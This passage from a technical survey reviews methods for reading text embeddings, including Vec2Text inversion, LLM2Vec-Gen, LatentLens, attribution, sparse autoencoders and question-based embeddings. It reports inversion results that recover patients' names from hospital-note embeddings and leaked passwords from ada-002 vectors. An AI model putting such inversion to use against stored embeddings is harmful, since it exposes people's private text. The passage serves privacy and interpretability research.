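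4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times. An optional search keeps several candidates in each round and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

One of the test sentences was about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954.

| Round | Cosine with target | Date of birth | Birthplace | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist |
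| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |

The first guess has the right name, month and country, but the wrong year and town, which sound as plausible as the true ones. In the second round, the day and the town are still wrong at a cosine of 0.99, so even a very close match between embeddings doesn't guarantee that the facts in the text are correct. The last round only restores a comma.

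The table shows how often Vec2Text recovered a text exactly from GTR-base, a small open embedder for search, and from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002.

| Embedder | Tokens per text | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| ada-002 | 32 | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| ada-002 | 81 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

An exact match requires the right words in the right order, so these vectors must contain much more than a bag of key tokens. The correction loop is essential for recovering that information. When Morris and colleagues trained a version that edits its guesses without using their embeddings, it recovered 4.2% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the full version. The first guess hardly matters. Starting from random tokens led to 50.0% exact matches after 20 rounds, compared with 51.6% when starting from the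 first model's guess.

### Recovery depends on the decoder and the text

A recovery rate is a lower limit on what a vector holds, since a better decoder might recover more. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the best GTR result, with 94.0% exact matches. For ada-002 they had only a decoder trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, because the one for 32 tokens was never released. On 32-token texts it recovered 4.8%, compared with the 60.9% published for the 32-token decoder. Both figures are for the same embedder, so most of the gap must come from the decoder.

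Exact wording also seems to depend on very fine differences between vectors. Seputis and colleagues rounded each number in the GTR embeddings to 8 bits and compared the decoded text with the original using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences with a maximum of 100. On ArguAna, one of the search datasets, BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0, while the search score stayed at 0.281. Details of an embedding that have almost no effect on similarity can therefore determine the text's wording. A decoder trained on rounded vectors might recover some of the loss.

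Elaasar and Lopes (2026) report the most recent recovery rates in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* They trained Vec2Text on two newer commercial embedders and on GTR-base, then tested it on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The decoder had at most five rounds of correction and no wider search, so the rates aren't comparable with the 92% above.

| Exact matches (%) | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
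|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The decoder recovered nearly twice as many health-related instructions as general ones from OpenAI's embeddings, though both came from the same collection. Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may explain this, since a decoder can complete them with little help from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they ran no test with a missing or shuffled embedding, so we can't tell how much of the recovered text the decoder read from the vector and how much it guessed.

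The differences between embedders are harder to explain by guessing, because all three were tested on the same texts with decoders of the same design. More of the wording can probably be recovered from OpenAI's vectors than from GTR's, though each figure comes from a single training run. The study didn't test recent open-weight embedders such as LLM2Vec or Qwen3-Embedding.

Vec2Text needs a new pair of models for every embedder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) avoids this by using a general language model to write candidate texts, guided by the embedding. A single correction model then refines them for any embedder. This method can recover what a text means without recovering its exact words. That may be enough to interpret an embedding, but success is harder to verify, because the details of a fluent sentence on the right subject may come from the language model rather than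 the embedding.

### An embedding of the expected reply

Vec2Text works on embeddings that weren't designed to be decoded, whereas *LLM2VEC-GEN* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2026) builds decoding into the embedder's training. Like InBedder, it represents a response instead of the input, but it learns from its own backbone's full replies rather than from short written answers. Training has four steps.

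1. The backbone writes a reply to each of 160,000 questions and requests.
2. A teacher model embeds each reply. The teacher is a version of LLM2Vec made from the same backbone without labelled data.
3. The researchers append ten new tokens to the question and run the backbone on it. The last-layer hidden states at these ten positions have to capture the reply, which the backbone has not been shown.
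4. Small networks transform the ten hidden states, and two losses measure the result.

The first loss compares the teacher's embedding of the reply, $e$, with $\hat e$, the average of the ten transformed vectors:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \lVert e - \hat e \rVert^2$$

For the second loss, the backbone runs again with ten transformed vectors $p^1, \dots, p^{10}$ as its prompt and has to predict the reply $r$ token by token:

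$$L_{\text{recon}} = -\sum_j \log P(r_j \mid p^1, \dots, p^{10}, r_{<j})$$

The second run doesn't include the question, so anything specific about the reply has to come from the ten vectors or the reply's earlier tokens. Training changes only the new tokens' vectors and the small networks, which together have 13 million parameters for Qwen3-4B. The backbone stays frozen and still works as a chat model. Embedding a new text takes one run and doesn't require generating the reply.

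With Qwen3-8B, this embedder averaged 61.9 on 41 MTEB tasks. Its teacher averaged 56.8, and a version of LLM2Vec trained on labelled pairs averaged 65.7.

BehnamGhader and colleagues examined the result by reading out tokens from the ten hidden states and by having the backbone generate text from the ten vectors.

| Input | Tokens listed | Decoded text |
|---|---|---|
| Where polar bears live and what their habitat is | Arctic, snow, ice, habitats, bears, polar | Polar bears are native to the Arctic |
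| What disk cleanup means on a computer | space, temporary, files, system, cleanup, disk | A Windows tool that frees disk space |
| A request for a video on how to commit fraud | illegal, laws, I, fraud, committing, fraudulent | A refusal |

"Arctic", "snow" and "ice" come from the answer, not the question. In the fraud example, "I" is probably the start of "I'm sorry". Someone who read these lists as summaries of the input would think the third text was about the law, but it was a request to break the law.

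The lists are weaker evidence than they look because BehnamGhader and colleagues took the top five tokens at each of the ten positions and printed only the meaningful ones. A list of six could therefore come from as many as 50 candidates. Ordinary embedders also point to associated words, such as "Nintendo" for a text about the Game Boy, and "Arctic" could be the same kind of association. The decoded refusal is also inconclusive because, as the researchers acknowledge, the backbone might refuse because the vectors contain the harmful request.

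Search results are better evidence that the vectors reflect the reply. On a test with 520 harmful requests, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 45.0 for finding harmful passages and its teacher scored 54.2 (lower is safer). The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of different harmful requests was 0.668, close to the 0.613 from the same embedder when it was instructed to repeat the request, so the refusals don't all share one generic vector.

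### Readable vectors and useful vectors

BehnamGhader and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with one loss at a time to see what each contributes. They also used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether each decoded text was a valid continuation of the input.

| Training | Score on ten MTEB tasks | Valid: Ubuntu questions | Valid: search questions | Valid: harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
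| Both losses | 67.9 | 83% | 81% | 83% |
| Alignment only | 67.5 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction only | 43.1 | – | – | – |

Without the reconstruction loss, the embeddings were almost as good, but the decoded text was nonsense. For a question about what artificial intelligence is, the model wrote about finding pairs of numbers whose sum is divisible by 4.

Vectors that score 67.5 carry information about the texts, but the frozen backbone can't use them as a prompt because nothing in the alignment loss rewards a format the backbone can use. A decoder trained afterwards on the same vectors might do much better. So a failure to decode, like an unreadable token list, doesn't show that an embedding lacks information about the text. Conversely, training vectors to reproduce replies doesn't by itself put similar texts close together, as the score of 43.1 shows.

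"Valid" is also a lenient standard. It means that the judge thought the text fit the question, not that the text is true or matches the reply the backbone would have written. On harder questions, the decoded text often drifted to a different subject. When one question asked which streaming service adapted the film *Snatch* as a series, the 8-billion-parameter version decoded its vectors into a claim about a British version of *The Sopranos*, and the 4-billion version named *Doctor Who*. For a question about the University of Kansas's fight song, the smaller version wrote about the University of Florida's mascot.

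In these examples, the decoded text kept the general subject (television series, university traditions) but replaced the specific details with others. Qwen3-4B did mention *Snatch* and the University of Kansas when it answered the questions directly, so either the encoding or the decoding lost those details.

The decoder's input also differs from the embedding a search engine would use. The decoder receives ten separate vectors, while the embedding is their average after a further transformation and has a tenth as many numbers. Averaging can discard differences between the ten vectors. Training the decoder to write from the single averaged vector would show how much of the reply the embedding retains.

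### Decoding one aspect at a time

*SemCSE-Multi* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) includes controls that most work on these decoders lacks. Its embedder gives each scientific abstract a separate 150-number embedding for each aspect of the study, such as the species, the ecosystem or the method. The data were mainly 37,786 abstracts about invasive species. A language model wrote up to four one-sentence summaries of each aspect, and contrastive training moved the embeddings of summaries from the same abstract closer together. A single encoder then learned to predict all the aspect embeddings from the abstract.

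The resulting embeddings are fairly specific. Similarities between the species embeddings correlated at 0.45 with a language model's ratings of how similar the species were, but only at 0.15 with experts' labels of the hypotheses the studies addressed.

To decode an aspect embedding, a small network learns to turn it into five input vectors that lead a frozen Llama 3 8B to reproduce the summary. Brinner and Zarrieß measured the perplexity of the true summaries. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. They repeated the measurement with the embedding of a different abstract and with no embedding.

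| Aspect | Matching embedding | Rebuilt from a map | Another abstract's embedding | No embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 5.00 | 5.94 | 13.94 | 37.87 |
| Ecosystem | 5.39 | 7.12 | 16.50 | 46.97 |
| Research question | 5.76 | 8.67 | 21.80 | 27.18 |
| Methodology | 5.37 | 6.67 | 16.37 | 94.08 |
| Recommendation | 13.14 | 17.82 | 27.14 | 65.50 |

The gain is easier to divide up in bits per token (the base-2 logarithm of perplexity). For species, the figure is 5.2 bits without an embedding, 3.8 with the wrong one and 2.3 with the right one. About half of the improvement occurs even with the wrong embedding, presumably because the decoder has learned how such summaries are usually worded. The other half, 1.5 bits, depends on having the right embedding. Someone who compared only the first and last columns of the table would attribute both halves to the right embedding.

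Even the 1.5 bits may be an overestimate. A wrong embedding misleads the decoder, for instance by making it assign high probability to the wrong species, so the decoder can do worse than one that has learned the usual wording and receives no embedding. Training such a decoder would give a fairer baseline.

The "rebuilt from a map" column shows how well the method can label empty areas of a two-dimensional map of the literature. The researchers placed an abstract on the map, noted its position and removed it. They then searched for a 150-number vector that maps to the same position and decoded it. For species, this kept more than four fifths of the 1.5 bits. That is useful for exploring a field, but it also shows that a decoder can get a good perplexity from little more than the text's neighbourhood, so a low perplexity is weak evidence that an embedding contains details that distinguish a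 text from its neighbours.

### Texts that are hard to guess

Another way to rule out guessing is to test the decoder on text that a language model can't predict. Morris and colleagues applied Vec2Text to hospital notes in which invented names had replaced the patients' real ones, so the rest of a note could give little clue to the name. The decoder's first guess contained the right full name in 10.8% of cases, rising to 89.2% after correction. The decoder must have obtained most of these names from the vectors. When it got a name wrong, it was sometimes very close, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson".

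Seputis and colleagues tested Vec2Text on embeddings of leaked passwords, which have little grammar or meaning to help a decoder. It recovered 36% of easy passwords (such as "mafia4"), 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones from ada-002 embeddings, although it was trained only on ordinary web passages. It recovered none from GTR embeddings. GTR's vectors might lack the information, but the decoder for them was trained on 32-token Wikipedia passages and may have been unable to produce anything as short as a password.

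Neither test isolates relations between words, which are the main reason to prefer a decoder to a token list. To test these, researchers could embed pairs of sentences that contain the same words but differ in meaning, such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", or a statement and its negation. A decoder that relies on patterns from its training would write the likelier sentence for both embeddings. The test should report accuracy on the unlikely sentences separately, because a decoder can get the likely ones right without using the vector. It should also include a baseline that returns the training text with the nearest embedding, to show whether the decoder does better than a search.

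### What a vector can hold

*Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2025) tests how much text a single vector can hold when storing text is its only purpose. The method adds one new token to a frozen language model and adjusts only that token's input vector to make the model reproduce a chosen text. Each text needs its own vector, optimised separately. The table shows how many of 20 texts each model reproduced exactly.

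| Model | 100 characters | 1,000 characters | Spanish web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The longer texts averaged more than 200 tokens. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, used the same 8-billion-parameter model on much longer texts. To separate the vector's contribution from the model's, they counted how many tokens the model predicted correctly with the vector and subtracted the number it predicted correctly without it. For passages of up to 1,568 tokens from published books, the gain averaged 1,094 tokens. The model could predict many of the remaining tokens from the preceding words alone.

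They repeated the experiment with random words, which a language model can't predict, and the maximum length fell to 792 tokens. But the vector contributed about the same number of bits in both cases (4,866 for the books and 4,541 for random words), so its capacity is better measured by how much uncertainty it removes than by the length of the text. Capacity also depends on the model that decodes the vector. Among models with around a billion parameters, the maximum length ranged from 128 to 512 tokens.

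These experiments counted a text as stored when the model predicted 99% of its tokens correctly, given the true preceding tokens each time. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that the remaining errors were mostly at the first or second token. When Llama 3.1 8B had to continue from its own output, one such error disrupted everything after it, and in one set of tests accuracy fell from 99.1% to 0.4%. Adding the text to the vector one token at a time solved the problem, and the model then reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens without error. The perplexities for SemCSE-Multi were also calculated using the true preceding tokens, so they too may overstate how well its decoder writes unaided.

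A vector that stores a text perfectly can still be useless as an embedding. Tarasov and colleagues found that different optimisation settings produced vectors that stored the same text equally well but were almost at right angles to each other, so they would look unrelated by cosine similarity. Placing such a vector before a prompt also lowered the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, even when the prompt included the original text. The researchers conclude that the vector can make the model recite the text without representing the text's meaning in a form the model can use for other tasks. Sastre and Rosá likewise couldn't get their model to use a stored text for anything except reproducing it.

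An ordinary embedder produces its vector in one run, without hundreds of rounds of adjustment, and it is trained to place matching texts close together, not to store them. The capacity results therefore don't show that an embedding of a long document contains the document. They do make lack of room in the vector an unlikely explanation when a decoder gets a name or date wrong in a short text. The embedder may have left the detail out, or the decoder may have failed to recover it, and only a better decoder or a direct test for that detail can show which happened.

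## Cross-checks with other ways of reading embeddings

Token readouts depend on the backbone's output layer, and trained decoders depend on what they learned from other texts. If either distorts the reading, using the same method on more embeddings won't reveal the problem, but comparing it with a method that works differently might. Researchers have also compared embeddings with stored words in context, divided similarity scores among pairs of words, broken vectors into learned features, and built vectors from answers to questions. Most of them worked with images or small BERT-style embedders, so the comparison with token readouts is usually indirect. LLM2Vec-Gen is an exception because it reads the same vectors in two ways.

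### Comparing a vector with words in context

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, replaced the output layer with a library of examples. Their method has three steps.

1. Run a language model on a large set of sentences and store the hidden state at each token, in several layers.
2. Compute the cosine between the vector of interest and every stored state.
3. Return the words whose states are closest, along with their sentences.

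The library held states from 2.99 million image captions. A neighbour might be "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", which is more specific than the token "clocks" alone. Because the caption is available, the method can also join fragments such as "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry".

Krojer and colleagues tested LatentLens and the logit lens on visual tokens, the vectors that represent patches of an image when a language model processes it. They gave GPT-5 the image with the patch marked and the top five words from each method. GPT-5 counted a vector as interpretable if at least one word described the patch, was conceptually related to it, or fitted something elsewhere in the image. On average across 15 models and all layers, 68% of the vectors were interpretable with LatentLens and 24% with the logit lens.

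That gap overstates the weakness of token readouts for text embeddings, because it is an average over all layers and the logit lens does badly in early ones. In late layers, where most text embeddings come from, the logit lens made 60 to 80% of vectors interpretable in the models built on OLMo. LatentLens fell to about 53% in the final layer of some of these models. But the logit lens did poorly even in late layers for three of the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained themselves.

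A more basic difference is that the logit lens can return continuations of a word instead of the word itself. In one LatentLens example, a picture of the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens gave "es" and "potato". Readouts of unmodified backbones have the same problem when the embedding comes from the last token.

LatentLens has its own bias. In two larger models, it made only 33 to 35% of vectors interpretable. In a November 2026 update, the researchers traced the low scores to "hub neighbours", a few stored states that were closest to most visual tokens whatever the picture showed. After they standardised each entry of the vectors, the figure was roughly 50 to 80% in every layer. Hubs resemble the common words that top many token lists. In both cases, correcting for something the vectors share makes the reading more specific.

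BehnamGhader and colleagues applied LatentLens to LLM2Vec-Gen, which represents a reply to the input instead of the input itself. Their library contained 150,000 replies by Qwen3-8B, plus the inputs they studied and the replies to those inputs. They printed two passages for each input.

| Input | Nearby passages |
|---|---|
| A request for a video on how to commit fraud | A refusal to help hack a bank's database; a warning that scams are illegal |
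| A request for code that steals data from a website | A refusal to explain how to make methamphetamine; a statement that ransomware is extortion |
| What disk cleanup means on a computer | A description of the program CCleaner; an explanation of Disk Cleanup |
| A sentence about checking publishers' policies | An outline of Facebook's content rules; a comment on the social scene in a novel |

Tokens such as "illegal" could simply be words associated with fraud. Refusals among the nearest passages are harder to explain that way, so they strengthen the case that the vectors represent a reply. The tokens sometimes indicated the subject of the request better than the passages did. For the request to steal data, the tokens included "website" and "phishing", while someone who relied on the nearest passages might think the request was about drugs.

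The library also held more than 150,000 replies but only a handful of inputs, so a vector that captured only the general style of a chatbot's reply would still have had replies as its neighbours. Equal numbers of questions and replies would make a fairer test. BehnamGhader and colleagues also chose to print passages that were meaningful, as they had with the tokens, so the agreement between the two methods doesn't establish how often either one succeeds.

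### Dividing a similarity score among pairs of words

Attribution methods explain a similarity score instead of a single vector. If an embedding were simply the sum of its words' vectors, the score would divide exactly. For "horses run" and "ponies trot", with each word's vector written as its first letter,

$$(h + r)\cdot(p + t) = h \cdot p + h \cdot t + r \cdot p + r \cdot t$$

and each term is the contribution of one pair of words. Real embedders mix the words together in every layer, so researchers have to estimate the contributions.

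Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, started from a blank reference made of padding tokens and moved in small steps towards the real text. At each step they recorded how sensitive every number in the embedding was to every number in the input, and then averaged the results into a matrix $J$. For texts $a$ and $b$ with references $r_a$ and $r_b$, the contribution of input entries $i$ and $j$ is

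$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \,(J_a^\top J_b)_{ij}\,(b - r_b)_j$$

Adding up the entries for each pair of tokens gives a table of contributions that sum to the similarity score. The sum is exact only if the blank reference scores zero with every text, so the method required adapting and fine-tuning the embedders. In the best one, this lowered the correlation on STS-B from 87.6 to 85.9. A later paper by the same researchers, *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (Moeller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2024), removes the need for fine-tuning by using approximate contributions.

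Nouns and verbs received the most weight. In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) found a similar pattern using BiLRP, a method that passes contributions back through the network layer by layer. They first tested it on a model trained to count the nouns two sentences share, where they knew which pairs should matter. BiLRP's attributions had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct ones, compared with 0.62 and 0.67 for two simpler methods. Vasileiou and Eberle then analysed 1,379 sentence pairs from STS-B. In SBERT, a BERT model fine-tuned for similarity, the largest contributions came from pairs of nouns, nouns paired with the end-of-sentence marker, and nouns paired with verbs.

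Nouns are prominent in attributions and also in token readouts, where Nie and colleagues traced the top tokens mostly to nouns, proper nouns and adjectives. Opitz and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Nikolaev and Padó that didn't use attribution. It compared sentences with controlled wording and found that shared nouns affected similarity more than shared predicates did. The methods seem to differ on verbs, which rank high in attributions but not in Nie and colleagues' analysis. This may not be a real conflict, because the models differ too.

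Nouns dominate partly because there are many noun pairs. Vasileiou and Eberle summed the contributions for each combination of word classes, so a common class can get a large total even if each of its pairs contributes little. If half the words in each sentence are nouns, a quarter of all pairs are noun-noun pairs. The average contribution per pair would show whether an embedder gives nouns more weight.

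Möller and colleagues' figures also suggest that a few prominent words rarely account for a score. In their best model, the largest 5% of contributions added up to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, so for some sentence pairs their sum was far larger than the score or had the opposite sign. Bringing the standard deviation below 5% took at least 78% of all token pairs. A list of ten tokens may therefore identify the topic of two texts correctly but explain poorly why their similarity is 0.8 and not 0.6.

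Attributions can be negative, which token lists cannot show. In one example, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence and lowered its similarity to the other sentence. Möller and colleagues saw this effect only when they attributed the score to vectors from earlier layers. When they used the output vectors, 95% of the contributions were positive and the effect of "poorly" disappeared. A token readout uses the output vector too, and it also tends to miss negation.

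This has little direct bearing on embedders built on large language models, though Vasileiou and Eberle did include SGPT in a small test on biomedical sentences. For very similar sentences, SGPT's five strongest token pairs included "miR-223" with "regulates", but also "regulated" with "of" and "of" with "cervical". SBERT's included "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "cancer" with "cancer". Function words rarely rank at the top of SGPT's token readouts, so the two methods' results appear to conflict here, though five pairs are too few to be sure. Larger tests would be slow because BiLRP needs a separate backward pass for each number in each embedding. With 768 numbers per embedding, one sentence pair took about two minutes on an older graphics card, and many newer embedders produce 4,096 numbers.

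Even a mathematically exact attribution can be wrong about which words are important, and the way to check is to change those words. *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026) does this for embedders that write out reasoning before they embed an image or text. It finds the reasoning tokens that contribute most to the scores of both a correct and an incorrect match, replaces them with padding and measures the scores again.

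### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own vocabulary for describing embeddings. It converts an embedding $h$ into a much longer list of features $z$, keeps only the strongest few, and tries to rebuild the embedding from them:

$$z = \text{top-}k\,(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = z\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat h$. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise in something that recurs across texts.

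Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained autoencoders on embeddings from SimLM, a BERT-style search embedder, for 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO. The autoencoders had 32 times as many features as the embedding has numbers. A language model named each feature from the passages that activated it most. For a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s, the strongest feature was "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960". A token list could contain "1960" and "income" but not show how they are connected.

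The number of active features involves a trade-off between how well search works with the rebuilt embeddings and how coherent the features are. Park and colleagues measured both. To test coherence, they gave GPT-4.1 mini nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out (guessing would give 10%).

| Average active features | Search score kept | Odd passage found |
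|---|---|---|
| 32 | 83% | 85.9% |
| 48 | 87% | 82.9% |
| 64 | 90% | 80.8% |
| 128 | 93% | 76.4% |

They also tested the feature descriptions with human annotators, a kind of test that token readouts lack. Annotators read the descriptions for one passage and picked it out of ten correctly 94.3% of the time over 600 passages. Given the features of a query and two passages, annotators also correctly predicted which passage SimLM would rank higher in at least 90% of cases. However, the nine wrong passages were chosen at random, so knowing the general topic would usually have been enough to pick the right one, and the top ten tokens might have worked nearly as well as the descriptions.

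Searching with only the features can be roughly compared with Nie and colleagues' token search. On MS MARCO, BM25 scored 18.3 out of 100, the full SimLM embeddings 41.1 and the features 36.8. About 65 features per passage therefore kept 81% of the embedder's lead over BM25. Nie and colleagues' decoded tokens kept between 1% and 67%, depending on the dataset and embedder, with at least 1,000 tokens per document. The features had an advantage, because Park and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the same passages that the test searched. Running a token search on the same model's embeddings would show whether learned features describe them more compactly than vocabulary tokens do.

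Autoencoder features that were active for many passages tended to be abstract and hard to interpret, so Park and colleagues gave more weight to rare ones before showing features to annotators. The bias towards uninformative common items therefore appears in the output layer, among an autoencoder's features and, as hubs, among LatentLens's neighbours.

Work on other embedders has continued, for example in Shin and Kim's *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The most useful next study for token readouts would apply an autoencoder to an embedder such as LLM2Vec and compare each feature's description with the tokens closest to that feature's direction.

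### Embeddings made of yes-or-no answers

A more radical option is to build vectors that people can read from the start. In a question-based embedding, each number is the answer to a fixed question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$e(x) = [a_1(x), \dots, a_m(x)], \qquad a_i(x) = 1 \text{ if } f_i(x) > \tau$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is a small model's estimate of the probability that the answer to question $i$ is yes, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Two texts are similar if they get the same answers, and the questions answered yes for both show why.

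The difficulty is the number of questions, which reaches 16,419 in one earlier system, CQG-MBQA. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, arranged theirs in four levels, from general to specific. They sorted 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster into five. For every cluster, GPT-4o-mini wrote questions that should be answered yes for the texts inside it and no for others. After they removed near-duplicates, the levels had 213, 861, 3,462 and 13,914 questions. Each specific question has a more general "parent" that should be answered yes whenever the specific question is, so a reader can look at a few parents instead of many specific questions.

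In Oda and colleagues' tests of similarity, clustering and search, using more questions improved results but left more to read. The third level offered the best balance, since the fourth added many questions for little improvement. Replacing specific questions with their parent questions made the explanation of a match shorter without affecting performance, because the embedding stayed the same.

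Their example is a search for the level at which blood pressure is too low. The query and a matching passage both got a yes to four of the questions shown, including whether the information related to health or medical conditions. These four reduce to two parent questions, about "enhancing understanding or skills" and "physical or anatomical concepts". Neither mentions blood pressure, which a good token readout would probably put near the top. Questions can express things that no single token can, such as a text's purpose, but the summary can lose the text's subject.

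It is still unclear how much performance embeddings lose when they are made readable. Oda and colleagues compared their system with CQG-MBQA, not with an ordinary embedder, so they measured the effect of using fewer questions but not the effect of using questions at all. They describe CQG-MBQA's quality as comparable to that of ordinary embedders. A year earlier, however, Opitz and colleagues wrote that question-based embeddings did not yet seem to match the best ordinary ones, and that their developers had mainly tested them against weak baselines or in a single domain.

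These embeddings are also less independent of ordinary ones than they look. The only input to the small models that answer the questions is the text's embedding from an ordinary model, UAE-large. They are trained to predict the answers a language model gave. Each answer is therefore a probe of UAE-large's vector and can't contain any information about the text that the vector lacks. As with any probe, a correct prediction can have more than one explanation.

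### Good scores without meaning

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) examined this weakness after trying to find out how language models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog. They trained simple models to predict the properties people had listed for everyday concepts from BERT's input vectors. They then shuffled the properties among the concepts, or replaced them with random numbers, and trained the models again. They also estimated a ceiling for each test by having the method predict the property lists from themselves.

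| Property list | Real | Ceiling | Shuffled | Ceiling when shuffled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

The Binder scores are correlations, and the others measure how well the top ten predicted properties match the real ones. The shuffled scores are less than half as high as the real ones, although Abdelhalim and colleagues describe them as nearly the same. As a percentage of their own ceilings, the McRae scores are 93% for real properties and 77% for shuffled ones, and the Binder scores are 82% and 51%. These figures suggest that a large part of each score requires no knowledge of meaning, and that the rest probably does.

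Another of their tests, which they take as evidence that the method ignores meaning, is weaker than it sounds. Replacing each concept's correct category with a random one lowered the McRae score only from 0.25 to 0.23, but we would expect a small drop because the other properties stayed correct.

They also studied attention maps, which show how strongly each position in a text draws on the others. When they shuffled the token vectors or added noise, the maps still looked linguistically sensible. Deeper in the network, each position's vector mixed information from several positions, so it no longer clearly represented one word.

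Token readouts need a shuffled comparison as much as trained mappings do. Unlike a trained mapping, a readout has no model to fit, so it can't learn the quirks of a set of labels, but function words can inflate its overlap scores in a similar way.

The mixing of positions also matters less, because a text embedding is meant to represent the whole text and nobody labels it with a single word. Mixing is a bigger concern for LatentLens, which labels each stored state with the word at its position, and for attributions to later layers. As with the attention maps, a list of words that looks sensible needs to be compared with one that should not look sensible, because people easily find patterns in such lists, especially when researchers print only the meaningful ones.

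### Controls for a readout study

Four controls would make token readouts much easier to interpret. Existing studies have used parts of them.

- Random vectors: researchers should read out artificial vectors with the same mean and spread as the real embeddings. Vectors spread evenly over all directions would be too easy a comparison, since they lack the shared component that favours common words. Nie and colleagues and Ram and colleagues compared trained embedders with their unmodified backbones, which shows the effect of training but not how good a list can look by chance. Abdelhalim and colleagues used random values, but as the properties to predict and not as the vectors.
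- Shuffled texts: each list should be scored against another text as well as its own. Abdelhalim and colleagues did this with properties, and Brinner and Zarrieß did it for their trained decoder. Nie and colleagues' overlap measures have no such comparison.
- A word-frequency baseline: a fixed list of the most common tokens would show how much credit they earn on any text, and the text's own rare words would show how good a simple keyword list can be. In search tests BM25 already plays this part, and Nie and colleagues included it. Their overlap measures lack an equivalent.
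- Blind human rating: people who don't know which method produced a list should match it to the right text, with similar texts among the wrong answers. Park and colleagues came closest, but with random wrong answers and autoencoder features instead of tokens. Krojer and colleagues used an AI judge and checked it against human labels on 1,020 cases, with an agreement of 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AI raters may be a reasonable substitute for some tasks. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.84 between language models' and people's scores on a task of finding the odd example out.
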